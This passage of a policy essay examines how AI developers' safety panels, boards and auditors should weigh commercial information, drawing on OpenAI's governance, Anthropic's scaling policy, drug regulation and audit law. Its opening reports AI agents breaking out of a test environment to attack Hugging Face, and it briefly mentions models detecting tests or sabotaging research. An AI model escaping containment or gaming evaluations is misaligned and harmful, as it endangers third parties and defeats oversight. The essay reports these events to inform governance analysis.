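Several of these ratings are little more than guesses, as the word "presumed" shows. The campaigners rate only one commitment in the table as fully met, the power to halt releases, for which they have sworn testimony. The first annual report, due about a year after the restructuring, could fill some of the gaps, and Not For Private Gain calls for it to explain when and how the SSC has used its authority.

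The doubt about paragraph 8 comes mainly from an incident in July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. On 27 June OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, which OpenAI patched before resuming the cyber evaluations on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days. The campaigners argue that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the attack, and they do not know whether anybody told the SSC about the earlier warnings.

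These events show poor safety management more clearly than they show that anyone acted for a forbidden reason. The staff may have wanted to keep a product on schedule, or they may have underestimated the agents. Even if a manager restarted the tests to save time, that probably would not have broken paragraph 8, which binds the PBC's directors and SSC members.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, deliberately left out or removed protections during its experiments, and missed signs that agents had escaped. Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. His office had served a subpoena in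 September. It claims that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

None of these allegations has been proved in court. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem since the attack. He said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, and that the company would keep working with the attorney general's office.

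Bonta's claims rest on California's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, under which the state can win by showing what OpenAI did and the danger it created, without proving what any director was thinking. That is much easier than proving a breach of paragraph 8. The lawsuit may still produce evidence about directors' reasons, because each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. *Musk v. Altman* was not about the SSC's release decisions either, but it revealed the two delays.

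### Proving that revenue carried no weight

Suppose a director votes to release a model, and a critic suspects that revenue influenced the vote. Delaware courts generally presume that directors acted in good faith, so the critic would have to find evidence. An email admitting the influence would settle the matter, but the director would not have written one if they were careful or had not noticed the influence.

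In its 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain hoped that the attorneys general would require the SSC to document each important decision at the time, with evidence that it had considered only the mission. Such records would help because they would set down the committee's reasons before anyone knew how the release turned out. But the people whose motives were in question would write them, and any competent lawyer can draft minutes that mention only the mission. It would be harder to make the minutes misleading if they included each member's risk estimate from before the commercial discussion, the level of risk the committee had agreed in advance to accept, and any commercial argument raised.

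A director could also turn a commercial reason into a mission reason. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, argues that all the leading AI companies eventually resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest, whatever their legal structure, and points to the rising cost of training and running AI systems. An OpenAI director might sincerely believe that this model's revenue will pay for safety research on the next one, or that a delay would let a less careful rival take the market. Both are arguments about what benefits humanity, so paragraph 8 appears to allow them. But if the committee accepts them, it will be weighing the company's cost of delay after all, as a mission reason.

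The mission's wording does little to prevent this. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* reports that the nonprofit's tax filing for 2024 dropped that word from an earlier promise to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". Directors are bound by the text in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the memorandum left unchanged, so the tax filing does not alter the rule. Even a mission that included "safely" would let a director argue that the safest course is for OpenAI to stay rich and ahead of its rivals.

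The nonprofit has a large financial interest of its own. When the restructuring took effect, it held 26% of the PBC, worth about $130 billion, and by September 2026 Not For Private Gain valued the stake at close to $200 billion. The nonprofit will also receive more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that this financial interest could bias the SSC towards speed. Because the nonprofit is a stockholder, paragraph 8 forbids directors to consider its financial gain. But the money would fund grants for medical research and AI safety, and a conscientious director could easily regard those grants as part of the mission.

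Decisions that hurt a developer's business are more persuasive than minutes. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes an essay in which OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at a real competitive disadvantage. If so, this counts against Lévesque's claim that financial interest always wins. But California was already investigating the Hugging Face attack that month, and another incident could have hurt OpenAI's business far more than the pause did, so a director who cared only about profit might also have chosen to pause.

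Christiano avoids the problem of motives by asking the world to judge AI developers on "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI's embedded assessors can examine a model's alignment and safeguards, which are easier to verify from outside than a director's reasons. On the day he announced he was joining the board, Christiano also published estimates of the risk that people will lose control of AI, at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He describes them as rough personal beliefs, and they concern AI as a whole, so nobody could use them to check a verdict on a single model. But if his estimates fall sharply after a year of attending PBC board meetings, the public will at least have a dated figure to ask him about.

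An auditor with access to many decisions could look for signs that the cost of delay had influenced the committee. For example, the committee might put the expected harm of twenty releases at roughly the same level, then delay eight of the ten that were cheap to delay and only two of the ten that were expensive to delay. This would suggest that cost had counted, although the expensive delays may also have been the ones that deprived the public of the most useful models, which the committee is allowed to consider. OpenAI's committee had made only two formal requests for delay by May 2026, far too few for such a comparison. The auditor would also need the commercial forecasts to tell which delays were expensive, and risk estimates from someone who had not seen those forecasts, because the committee's own estimates might already reflect the cost of delay.

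## The case for giving panels the commercial picture

Tests can show how often a system fails, but they rarely show how many people will use it, who those people are or what they would use instead. The developer's sales and product teams have usually studied all of this. A panel that sees no commercial information may miss the best evidence of how far a fault would spread. It may also overlook what users lose when it refuses a release, or recommend something the company can't do.

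Schuett and colleagues made an early version of this argument in 2023, when they proposed letting an ethics board advise on commercial strategy and partnerships so that it could argue for a more cautious plan. By the time a finished model reaches a safety panel, the company may have already promised it to customers and used it to raise money. Advising on the plan could therefore prevent more harm than reviewing the finished model.

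Some developers have since brought commercial questions into their safety policies. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, such as partnerships to deploy a model, for consistency with the policy. A contract can be safety evidence because it may show who will get the model and what they will connect it to. Every three to six months, the company also publishes a Risk Report, which must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report, so they read about benefits and risks together.

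### Exposure without revenue

Suppose tests suggest that a chatbot will cause two serious harms per million users a month. The panel should expect 20 cases a month if the developer forecasts 10 million users, and 1,000 if it forecasts 500 million. A panel that would accept 20 cases might refuse 1,000, or ask for stronger safeguards first, even though the system and the test results are the same.

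Revenue per user adds nothing to this estimate. Let *h* be the number of harms per user, *N* the number of users and *r* the revenue per user. Then

expected harm = *h* × *N*, and revenue = *r* × *N*.

With 10 million users, the panel should expect 20 cases whether each user pays $2 a month or $20, although monthly revenue would be $20 million in the first case and $200 million in the second. The panel also can't estimate harms from revenue alone, because $200 million could come from 10 million people paying $20 or from 100 million paying $2, and the larger group would suffer ten times as many harms. The developer can therefore show the panel the exposure forecast and withhold the revenue forecast without making the harm estimate worse. Members could still estimate revenue by multiplying the user numbers by a published price, which is why the gatekeeper delays those numbers.

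Price can affect risk by influencing who signs up. A free chatbot will probably attract more children than one that costs $200 a month, and a business customer may connect a chatbot to payroll or medical records. These facts can change *h*, so the panel needs them. But the developer can state them directly, for example by giving the expected share of users under 18 and the hours a typical person will spend with the system.

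The exposure forecast also helps the panel decide how much to trust a small trial, because a trial with no harms may be enough for a modest launch but is poor evidence for a very large one. At two harms per million users, a month's trial with 10,000 people has about a 98% chance of producing no cases. A much more dangerous system could pass the same trial. When *n* people use a product and none of them is harmed, statisticians often take 3/*n* as a rough upper limit on the true rate. For 10,000 people the limit is 300 per million, which would mean 3,000 cases a month among 10 million users and 150,000 among 500 million.

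User numbers matter for rare disasters too. In May 2025, Anthropic explained why its security standard did not have to cover certain employees who might steal a model. The standard guarded against chemical and biological threats that involved "large numbers of users having access to unguarded models", and a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, was more likely than theft to give them that access. If each million users brings a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster every month, the monthly chance is about 0.1% with 10 million users and 4.9% with 500 million. User numbers matter much less if the danger is that a model will sabotage research inside the company. To assess that danger, the panel would need to know how heavily the company's staff rely on the model.

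An exposure forecast can be badly wrong, and the developer may want to give investors a high number and the safety panel a low one. The panel should therefore ask for the forecast that the finance team uses, with the revenue removed. It can also make its approval conditional in case the forecast is too low. If members would accept at most 100 cases a month, they can approve the chatbot for up to 50 million users and require another review before the company exceeds that number. Schuett and colleagues describe a related method, staged release, in which the developer releases a smaller model first, and larger ones only if it sees no significant misuse. OpenAI used this method for its early language model GPT-2.

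### The cost of refusing and the choices available

Refusing a release can harm the public. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, acknowledges that the same cyber capabilities can help people protect vulnerable systems and help criminals attack them. If a panel delays a model that is good at finding security flaws, a hospital may miss a flaw it would otherwise have fixed. Under the delay rule, such losses count against waiting, so a panel that decides on release needs some estimate of them.

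Forecast revenue from a new model can be far from what users would lose if its release were delayed. Suppose a subscriber can pay $20 a month for either the old model or the new one, and values the old one at $26 and the new one at $30. A month's delay costs that subscriber $4, although the sales forecast may count the full $20 as revenue from the new model. A free tool that helps people understand their medical letters could be worth a lot to them and bring in no revenue. Revenue is some evidence of value, because people don't usually pay for things they don't value, but the panel would learn more from evidence of what people do with the system and what they would use instead.

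Members also need to know what the company can realistically do, or executives can easily dismiss their advice. Suppose a panel wants staff to read every conversation that a safety filter flags. If the chatbot has 500 million daily users and the filter flags one conversation a day for every thousand users, staff would have to read 500,000 conversations a day. The company would probably drop the recommendation. A panel that knew these numbers could have asked for automatic blocking instead. Here again, members need the expected number of users and perhaps the size of the review team, but not the revenue.

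If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group finds a system's safeguards inadequate, it can recommend better ones or different conditions of release. It tries to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. To judge what would be disruptive, members must know something about the product and its schedule. To keep the schedule from biasing them, they could first decide how much protection the system needs, and only then ask product staff for the least disruptive way to provide it.

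### What rivals are doing

Competitive information is harder to separate, because a rival's new model can both threaten a developer's sales and change how much harm the developer's own release would do. According to the marginal risk argument, a panel should judge a release by how much it adds to existing danger. Suppose criminals have a 5% chance of carrying out a major cyberattack this year using other companies' models, and a new release would raise that to 5.2%, an increase of 0.2 percentage points. If no comparable model existed, the same release might raise the chance from 1% to 3%, an increase ten times as large. A panel that knew nothing about other models could not tell these cases apart.

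Anthropic and OpenAI both allow competitors' conduct to affect their safety decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The current version, in force since July 2026, sets out three situations in which competitors affect what Anthropic must do. OpenAI's clause on competitors dates from April 2025.

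| Situation | What the developer commits to or may do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | It will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead". |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety | It will match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed to do so. |
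| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost | It will make "a significant effort" to match the protection, but will not necessarily delay. |
| OpenAI has "rigorously" confirmed that a rival has developed or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | It "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires, if this does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and share information to prove it. |

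Anthropic uses "highly capable" to mean, roughly, that a model could replace all the company's researchers and engineers or that AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless a rival's bad behaviour gives it a reason to relax them, while Anthropic promises a delay only if it is ahead or its rivals are careful too. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

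OpenAI may soon change its clause. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to classify GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic defends its approach as an answer to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. One objection is that judging developers by marginal risk lets rivalry set the standard. Suppose ten developers each add half a percentage point to the chance of a disaster. Each can call its own share small, but together they add about five points. Fortune (2025) listed OpenAI's clause among the criticisms of its new framework. The clause requires OpenAI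 to stay more protective than the rival, but if the rival cuts its safeguards again, OpenAI could cut its own again and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk should limit this, although OpenAI gives no figure for a "meaningful" increase.

Competition doesn't determine every decision a developer makes. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September 2026, so the delay is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if its main rival were advancing quickly.

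Marginal risk also depends on facts that developers may not have. OpenAI says it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Without that knowledge, OpenAI would probably struggle to "rigorously" confirm that a rival's safeguards are worse. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which of its three situations applies. A panel that hears about rivals only from the strategy team, which wants to launch, should ask an outside evaluator to check what the team says about them.

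Anthropic's procedure gives its directors competitive information when it is most likely to affect the decision. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report, then share it with the board and the Trust. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, both bodies must approve it themselves. When the company relies on marginal risk and considers the industry-wide danger high, the report must compare Anthropic's models and protections with its rivals' and explain how the comparison affected the assessment. It must also describe the benefits of continuing, which may include Anthropic's ability to contribute to safety research. The company's commercial survival can therefore count as a public benefit in the analysis, much as a director at OpenAI could present revenue as serving the mission.

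To judge marginal risk, a panel needs to know what rival models can do, how well their safeguards work and who can get access to them. It can use much of this information without seeing a market forecast. The market share the developer would lose by waiting has no bearing on marginal risk. But a rival's launch date is relevant if the panel has to decide whether a delay would prevent harm or only postpone it until the rival creates the same danger next week.

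Shared standards would make some of these comparisons easier. OpenAI has proposed capability thresholds that developers could cross only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. It argues that such standards would keep cautious developers from falling behind, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. OpenAI has also decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though the figures are commercially sensitive. If other developers did the same, panels could compare models without relying on a company's private intelligence about its rivals. But panels would still need separate evidence about safeguards, because perplexity measures capability.

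### The dispute over risk assessment and risk management

American regulators had a similar argument about chemicals. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, some businesses complained that agencies let their policy preferences influence their science, and an industry group proposed a central scientific panel to assess risks for the agencies. Congress called for a study, and in 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, which specialists call the Red Book.

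The Red Book divided risk assessment into four tasks. Scientists ask whether a substance causes a particular harm, how the harm varies with the dose, and how many people are exposed to it and in what amounts. They then combine the answers into an estimate of the risk. Risk management is the choice of what to do, which also depends on costs, politics and engineering. Under this division, an AI developer's exposure forecast belongs to assessment and its revenue forecast to management.

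The committee wanted agencies to keep assessment and management distinct in their thinking and their documents. But it advised against moving them into separate organisations, partly because assessors who lost contact with regulators might produce work that regulators could not use. It also recommended written guidelines for judgements that science cannot settle, such as how to use tests on rats to estimate the danger to people. An AI panel could similarly agree in advance how to treat a good result when the model may have detected that it was being tested.

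Later National Research Council committees recommended involving decision-makers earlier. *Understanding Risk* (1996) argued that a technically sound assessment could still fail by answering the wrong question. It recommended that officials and the people affected by a decision help define the problem from the start and keep discussing it with scientists during the analysis. *Science and Decisions* (2009) went further, advising agencies to identify the possible courses of action first, then design an assessment that could distinguish between them. But it still insisted that managers' preferences should not improperly influence the assessment.

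For an AI release, executives would first tell the panel their options. They could release the hypothetical chatbot to all 500 million expected users, restrict it to 10 million subscribers, or spend a month on a safeguard that halves the failure rate before releasing it to everyone. The panel would estimate 1,000 cases a month for the first option, 20 for the second and 500 for the third. Executives could then weigh these figures against each option's benefits and drawbacks. The panel could give this usable advice without learning how much money any option would make.

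Executives could still bias the result by choosing the options. If they offered only immediate release or cancellation, the panel might approve a release that it would have delayed by a month if given the choice. Members should therefore be able to add options, and the record should show who proposed each one.

### Two bodies in British medicine

British medicine goes further than the Red Book recommended and gives the two judgements to separate organisations. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides whether a company may sell a medicine, based on its quality, safety and efficacy but not its price. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) then advises whether the National Health Service in England should pay for it.

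NICE compares a treatment's extra cost with its extra benefit, measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health. A new drug that costs £10,000 more per patient than the existing treatment and adds half a QALY costs £20,000 per QALY gained. For many years NICE generally approved treatments that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. Companies often offer the health service confidential discounts, and NICE's committees see them because they cannot judge value for money without the real price.

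The two bodies can disagree about the same drug. In August 2024, the MHRA licensed lecanemab, a treatment for early Alzheimer's disease, and NICE published draft guidance against funding it on the same day. The MHRA found that the benefits outweighed the risks for certain patients, while NICE considered the benefits too small to justify the cost. Patients and doctors could see that money was the obstacle to NHS treatment. If one committee had made both decisions and rejected the drug, patients and doctors might have wondered whether it was unsafe.

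The arrangement also keeps commercial pressure away from the safety decision. In December 2025, as part of a deal with the United States on drug prices and tariffs, the British government agreed to raise NICE's usual range to £25,000–£35,000. The deal changed how much the health service would pay for drugs, but the MHRA's test for whether a drug is safe enough to sell stayed the same.

An AI equivalent of licensing drugs separately from negotiating their prices would need a safety body that could refuse a release, and a second body that could see the forecasts but not overrule a refusal. Most developers' arrangements differ from this. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, although the board's safety committee can still halt a release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide both whether a risk assessment is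 adequate and whether to go ahead.

The safety body would have to give benefits some weight. The MHRA may license a cancer drug that prolongs life despite severe side effects that it would reject in a cold remedy. An AI safety body would likewise need evidence of how a model benefits its users, as well as the exposure forecast. After release, it would need actual user numbers and reports of harm, as the MHRA collects reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients.

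The second body would be harder to create. A developer's executives could not do NICE's job, because NICE advises the health service that buys the drug, while executives represent the seller. The body would need independent members and a public method for comparing benefits with harms. AI has no accepted equivalent of the quality-adjusted life year, and it would be hard to measure better software, lost jobs and a small chance of catastrophe on one scale. The body would also have to represent people who never use the product. A patient who takes a risky medicine hopes to benefit from it, but a cyberattack carried out with an AI model could shut down a hospital that has never used one.

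## The case that appointment, pay and authority matter more than information

A developer that chooses its safety advisers, pays them and can ignore their advice doesn't need a forecast to influence the outcome. It can pick people who already think the technology is safe, sway them with the prospect of another contract, or release the system over their objections. Keeping forecasts from such advisers would remove a minor source of bias without reducing the company's control.

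A hypothetical example shows how authority can matter more than information. Suppose a panel objects to 60 of every 100 dangerous models if it sees commercial forecasts, and to 80 if it doesn't. If the company always obeys, withholding the forecasts stops 20 more dangerous models. If the company obeys only one objection in ten, withholding them stops only two more, eight instead of six. Making objections binding would raise the total from six to 60, even if the panel still saw every forecast.

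The choice of members can matter as much. With the month-long fix, the company should delay if the chance of an accident is above 1.5%. Suppose half of all qualified experts would put it at 1% and the other half at 2%. A panel of five picked at random would have a majority for delay about half the time. A developer that had read the experts' published work could pick five from the lower group and be sure of approval. All five would give their honest opinion, so making them record it before seeing the forecast would not change the result.

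Pay gives advisers a commercial interest of their own. An outside evaluator that earns $500,000 a year from a developer, and hopes to keep the contract for ten years, could lose $5 million by annoying its client. It can work this out without seeing the developer's revenue forecast. It would also struggle to replace the client, because few companies build the most advanced models.

### OpenAI's council on well-being

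The best-documented AI example is OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. OpenAI selected the members and kept the final decisions for itself. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it said the council would advise on product, research and policy decisions, but that OpenAI "remains accountable for the choices we make". On 14 October 2025 it introduced eight members, most of them researchers in fields such as psychology and human-computer interaction. Some had already advised OpenAI informally on parental controls, including how to word the message that tells parents their teenager may be in distress. OpenAI's announcement, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), does not mention pay.

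Hours later, Sam Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer "erotica for verified adults" from December, in a post quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary*. The timing surprised OpenAI's staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The council had held its first in-person session the week before.

A Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, made the council's objections public. Members had expressed strong reservations about the plan to allow erotic chats, but OpenAI told them it was going ahead. When they met company representatives in January 2026, they were unanimous and furious. They warned that the chats could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access them. One member, referring to users who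 had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder says the council voted, but the Journal reports only that members were unanimous.

There was evidence for the fear about minors. OpenAI planned to keep children out with software that guesses a user's age from their behaviour, and at one point this software mistook about 12% of minors for adults. At that rate, it would have let in about 12 million of the roughly 100 million under-18s who used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI replied that its software performed about as well as the rest of the industry's and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

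Other reports put the error rate at about 10%, which The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) takes to mean that the software could misclassify one user in ten. That is a different measure, because it includes adults misclassified as minors, who would only lose access to a feature. To judge the danger to children, the council needed to know the error rate for minors and how many minors use ChatGPT, not what the feature would earn.

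It is unclear whether anyone showed the council a revenue forecast, but members could easily have guessed that OpenAI expected to profit from explicit content. In an August 2025 podcast, Altman said he was proud that the company had not added a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT. He was discussing short-term choices that would "really juice growth or revenue" but conflict with the company's long-term goals (Fortune, 2025). The Journal later wrote that he had suggested explicit content would probably increase both growth and revenue.

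If members never saw a commercial forecast, the council was already blinded, and OpenAI still overrode it. If they did see one, it persuaded none of them. An information rule would not have made the advice clearer or more influential in either case.

### Why OpenAI shelved the feature

OpenAI missed its December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the feature again. A spokesperson said this was to concentrate on "work that is a higher priority for more users right now" (Android Authority, *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users*, 2026). The Journal's sources said that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed. Two months after the council unanimously objected, OpenAI still intended to release the feature eventually.

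Later that month the company put the plan on hold indefinitely. It told the Financial Times that it first wanted long-term research on the effects of erotic chats and emotional attachment, according to Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). Emotional dependence was one of the council's main worries, so the council's advice may have had some effect.

But OpenAI had several other reasons to stop. Engineers had trained earlier models to avoid sexual content, and when they reversed this, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reports that some staff thought the project had little to do with OpenAI's mission, and that one senior employee left over it. The company faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. It also wanted to drop what it called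 "side quests", and closed its video app Sora the same week.

Investors objected too. Some asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web suggests that this objection may have been decisive, though no public evidence settles whether it was. If it was, a commercial forecast helped to stop a product that the safety advisers could not. But the same investors might have pressed OpenAI to launch if they had expected a large profit, so their caution is no substitute for a panel with authority.

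OpenAI had still not set a launch date by September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper. ChatGPT's restrictions on erotic content remained in force.

An employee who gives unwelcome advice has more to lose than a member of an outside council. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led OpenAI's product policy team, told colleagues that she opposed the erotic feature and thought the protections for children were too weak. OpenAI later dismissed her, alleging that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* reports that the company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Neither outsiders nor most colleagues deciding whether to speak up can tell which account is right. Korbak and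 colleagues describe a similar effect after their own dismissals, which they say left everyone at OpenAI "guessing where the line is". Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to their letter with an internal memo and a public statement.

### The European Union's scientific panel

The European Union regulates who may sit on its panel. Under Article 68 of the AI Act, the European Commission selects the experts, who must show they are independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone, and each must publish a declaration of interests. The EU's AI Office must have procedures to "actively manage and prevent" conflicts of interest.

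The panel only advises, but it advises a public authority. If its experts suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the AI Office a formal alert. The Commission can then demand documents, have independent experts test the model and, if necessary, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. OpenAI's well-being council could take its objections only to OpenAI.

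The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, doubted that the Commission could manage conflicts of interest. Its 2024 letter *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, sent before the panel existed, quoted David Michaels, a former head of the American workplace safety agency: "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." The letter argued that AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks to influence regulators indirectly.

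The public can learn from a declaration of interests that a company paid for a professor's laboratory, but not whether the professor would have judged the company's model more harshly without the money. "Independence" also needs a definition. A panel could reasonably exclude somebody who consults for a developer today, but it is harder to decide about a researcher who accepted free computing time from one three years ago, or whose former students now work for one.

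ICCL also wanted strict rules because developers could challenge the Commission's decisions in court if the panel was not objectively impartial. A drug company had won such a challenge in March 2024, after the European Medicines Agency consulted an expert who was working on a rival product. An adviser with ties to a competitor may want to keep a product off the market, which is a good reason for Article 68 to require independence from all providers, not only the one under review.

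The difficulty is finding enough independent experts. ICCL quoted an American official who said it was "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert". It then argued that the Commission would have little trouble filling the panel, because the EU and its member states fund the best academics in their fields. These claims are hard to reconcile, since a professor can hold public and corporate grants at the same time. ICCL suggested that if the Commission did run short, it could put experts with conflicts on the Act's separate advisory forum. A safety panel could similarly let a developer's former engineer explain how a system works, then ask the engineer to leave before members make their estimates.

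Rules on independence should also cover the jobs advisers take afterwards. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists Sara Johansen of Stanford among the council's founding members. By June 2026, OpenAI's list of members had shrunk from eight names to six and no longer included her. In August, OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) quoted a Dr. Sara Johansen, apparently the same person, as the company's head of mental health and well-being product policy. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced anyone's advice, and hiring an expert may well improve the product. But members of a panel that decides on releases should probably have to wait a year or two before joining a developer they have judged, so that the prospect of a job doesn't cast doubt on their decisions.

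### Who should choose and pay auditors

Most proposals for outside audits of AI developers let the developer choose the auditor, as the White House Accord does. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year.

AB 1405 in California and SB 315 in Illinois both address auditors' independence. The Californian bill, introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and let people report misconduct. A register could expose incompetent or dishonest auditors, but it would do less to stop a developer from choosing the same honest but lenient auditor every year.

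American financial law goes somewhat further. After the accounting frauds at Enron and other companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring and paying a listed company's auditor. It also banned auditors from selling many other services to the same client and created a public board to inspect audit firms. But the auditor's fee still comes from the company, and the committee can still replace the auditor.

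The strongest evidence for not letting companies choose their own reviewers comes from a field experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied plants that had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution.

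The experiment changed several things at once, so its results cannot separate the effect of random assignment from that of the repeat measurements. Chimney smoke is also easier to check than AI safety, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney a week later. Nobody can quickly check an estimate that a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. An AI version would work best for measurements that can be repeated, such as how often a safeguard fails when testers attack it.

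Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audit systems in several industries and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to hold AI developers to account. They argue that the result depends on how institutions choose auditors, give them access and act on their findings. For a frontier developer, the main options would be:

| Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main remaining weakness |
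|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | An auditor may soften a report to keep the contract. |
| The developer, from a public register | The developer | The developer can pick the most lenient auditor on the register. |
| A public body, at random from a vetted list | All developers, through a common fund | The auditor still relies on the developer for access and may hope to work there later. |
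| A public body, using its own staff | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | Politicians may press for leniency, and specialists may earn much more in industry. |

With random assignment and a common fund, the hypothetical evaluator's $5 million would no longer depend on pleasing one developer. Developers might reasonably object to letting a stranger handle a model that criminals could steal, or to an auditor who also works for a rival. The public body could vet auditors' security in advance and let a developer reject one for a stated conflict of interest. If developers could reject auditors without giving a reason, they would soon be choosing their own auditors again.

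Such a system may be hard to pass into law. Credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to bad mortgage investments before the financial crisis. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board, rather than the agencies' customers, choose which agency made the first rating. Congress replaced the plan with a study, and regulators never set up the board.

Experts can also organise themselves without a law. In September 2026, after OpenAI approached mathematicians for advice, some of them formed their own advisory body, whose members are unpaid. A self-appointed group can criticise a company without worrying about losing a fee or a seat. But it has no right to see the company's unreleased work and cannot make the company listen.

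### Independent members and what they see

What independent experts are shown can still sway their judgment. Suppose a public body picks five unpaid experts at random, none of whom has dealt with the developer. If the developer tells them that a month's delay would cost $15 million, they could still let that figure lower their estimate of the risk. Dror's argument that honest experts can't see their own biases applies to them too. The developer could also show them an impressive demonstration and leave out the failures.

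Going unpaid can make panel members easier to influence. Volunteers with full-time jobs have less time to read raw test results, so they rely more on the company's summaries. They may also worry about losing access to unreleased models and famous executives. If only people with another income can afford to serve, some of that income may come from industry. Paying members from public money would avoid much of this.

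Even so, independent members whom the developer cannot dismiss can do more about a misleading presentation. They can demand the complete results, invite a critic to the meeting or publish a dissent. Advisers whom the developer appoints and can replace may hesitate to do any of these things, whether or not they have seen a forecast.

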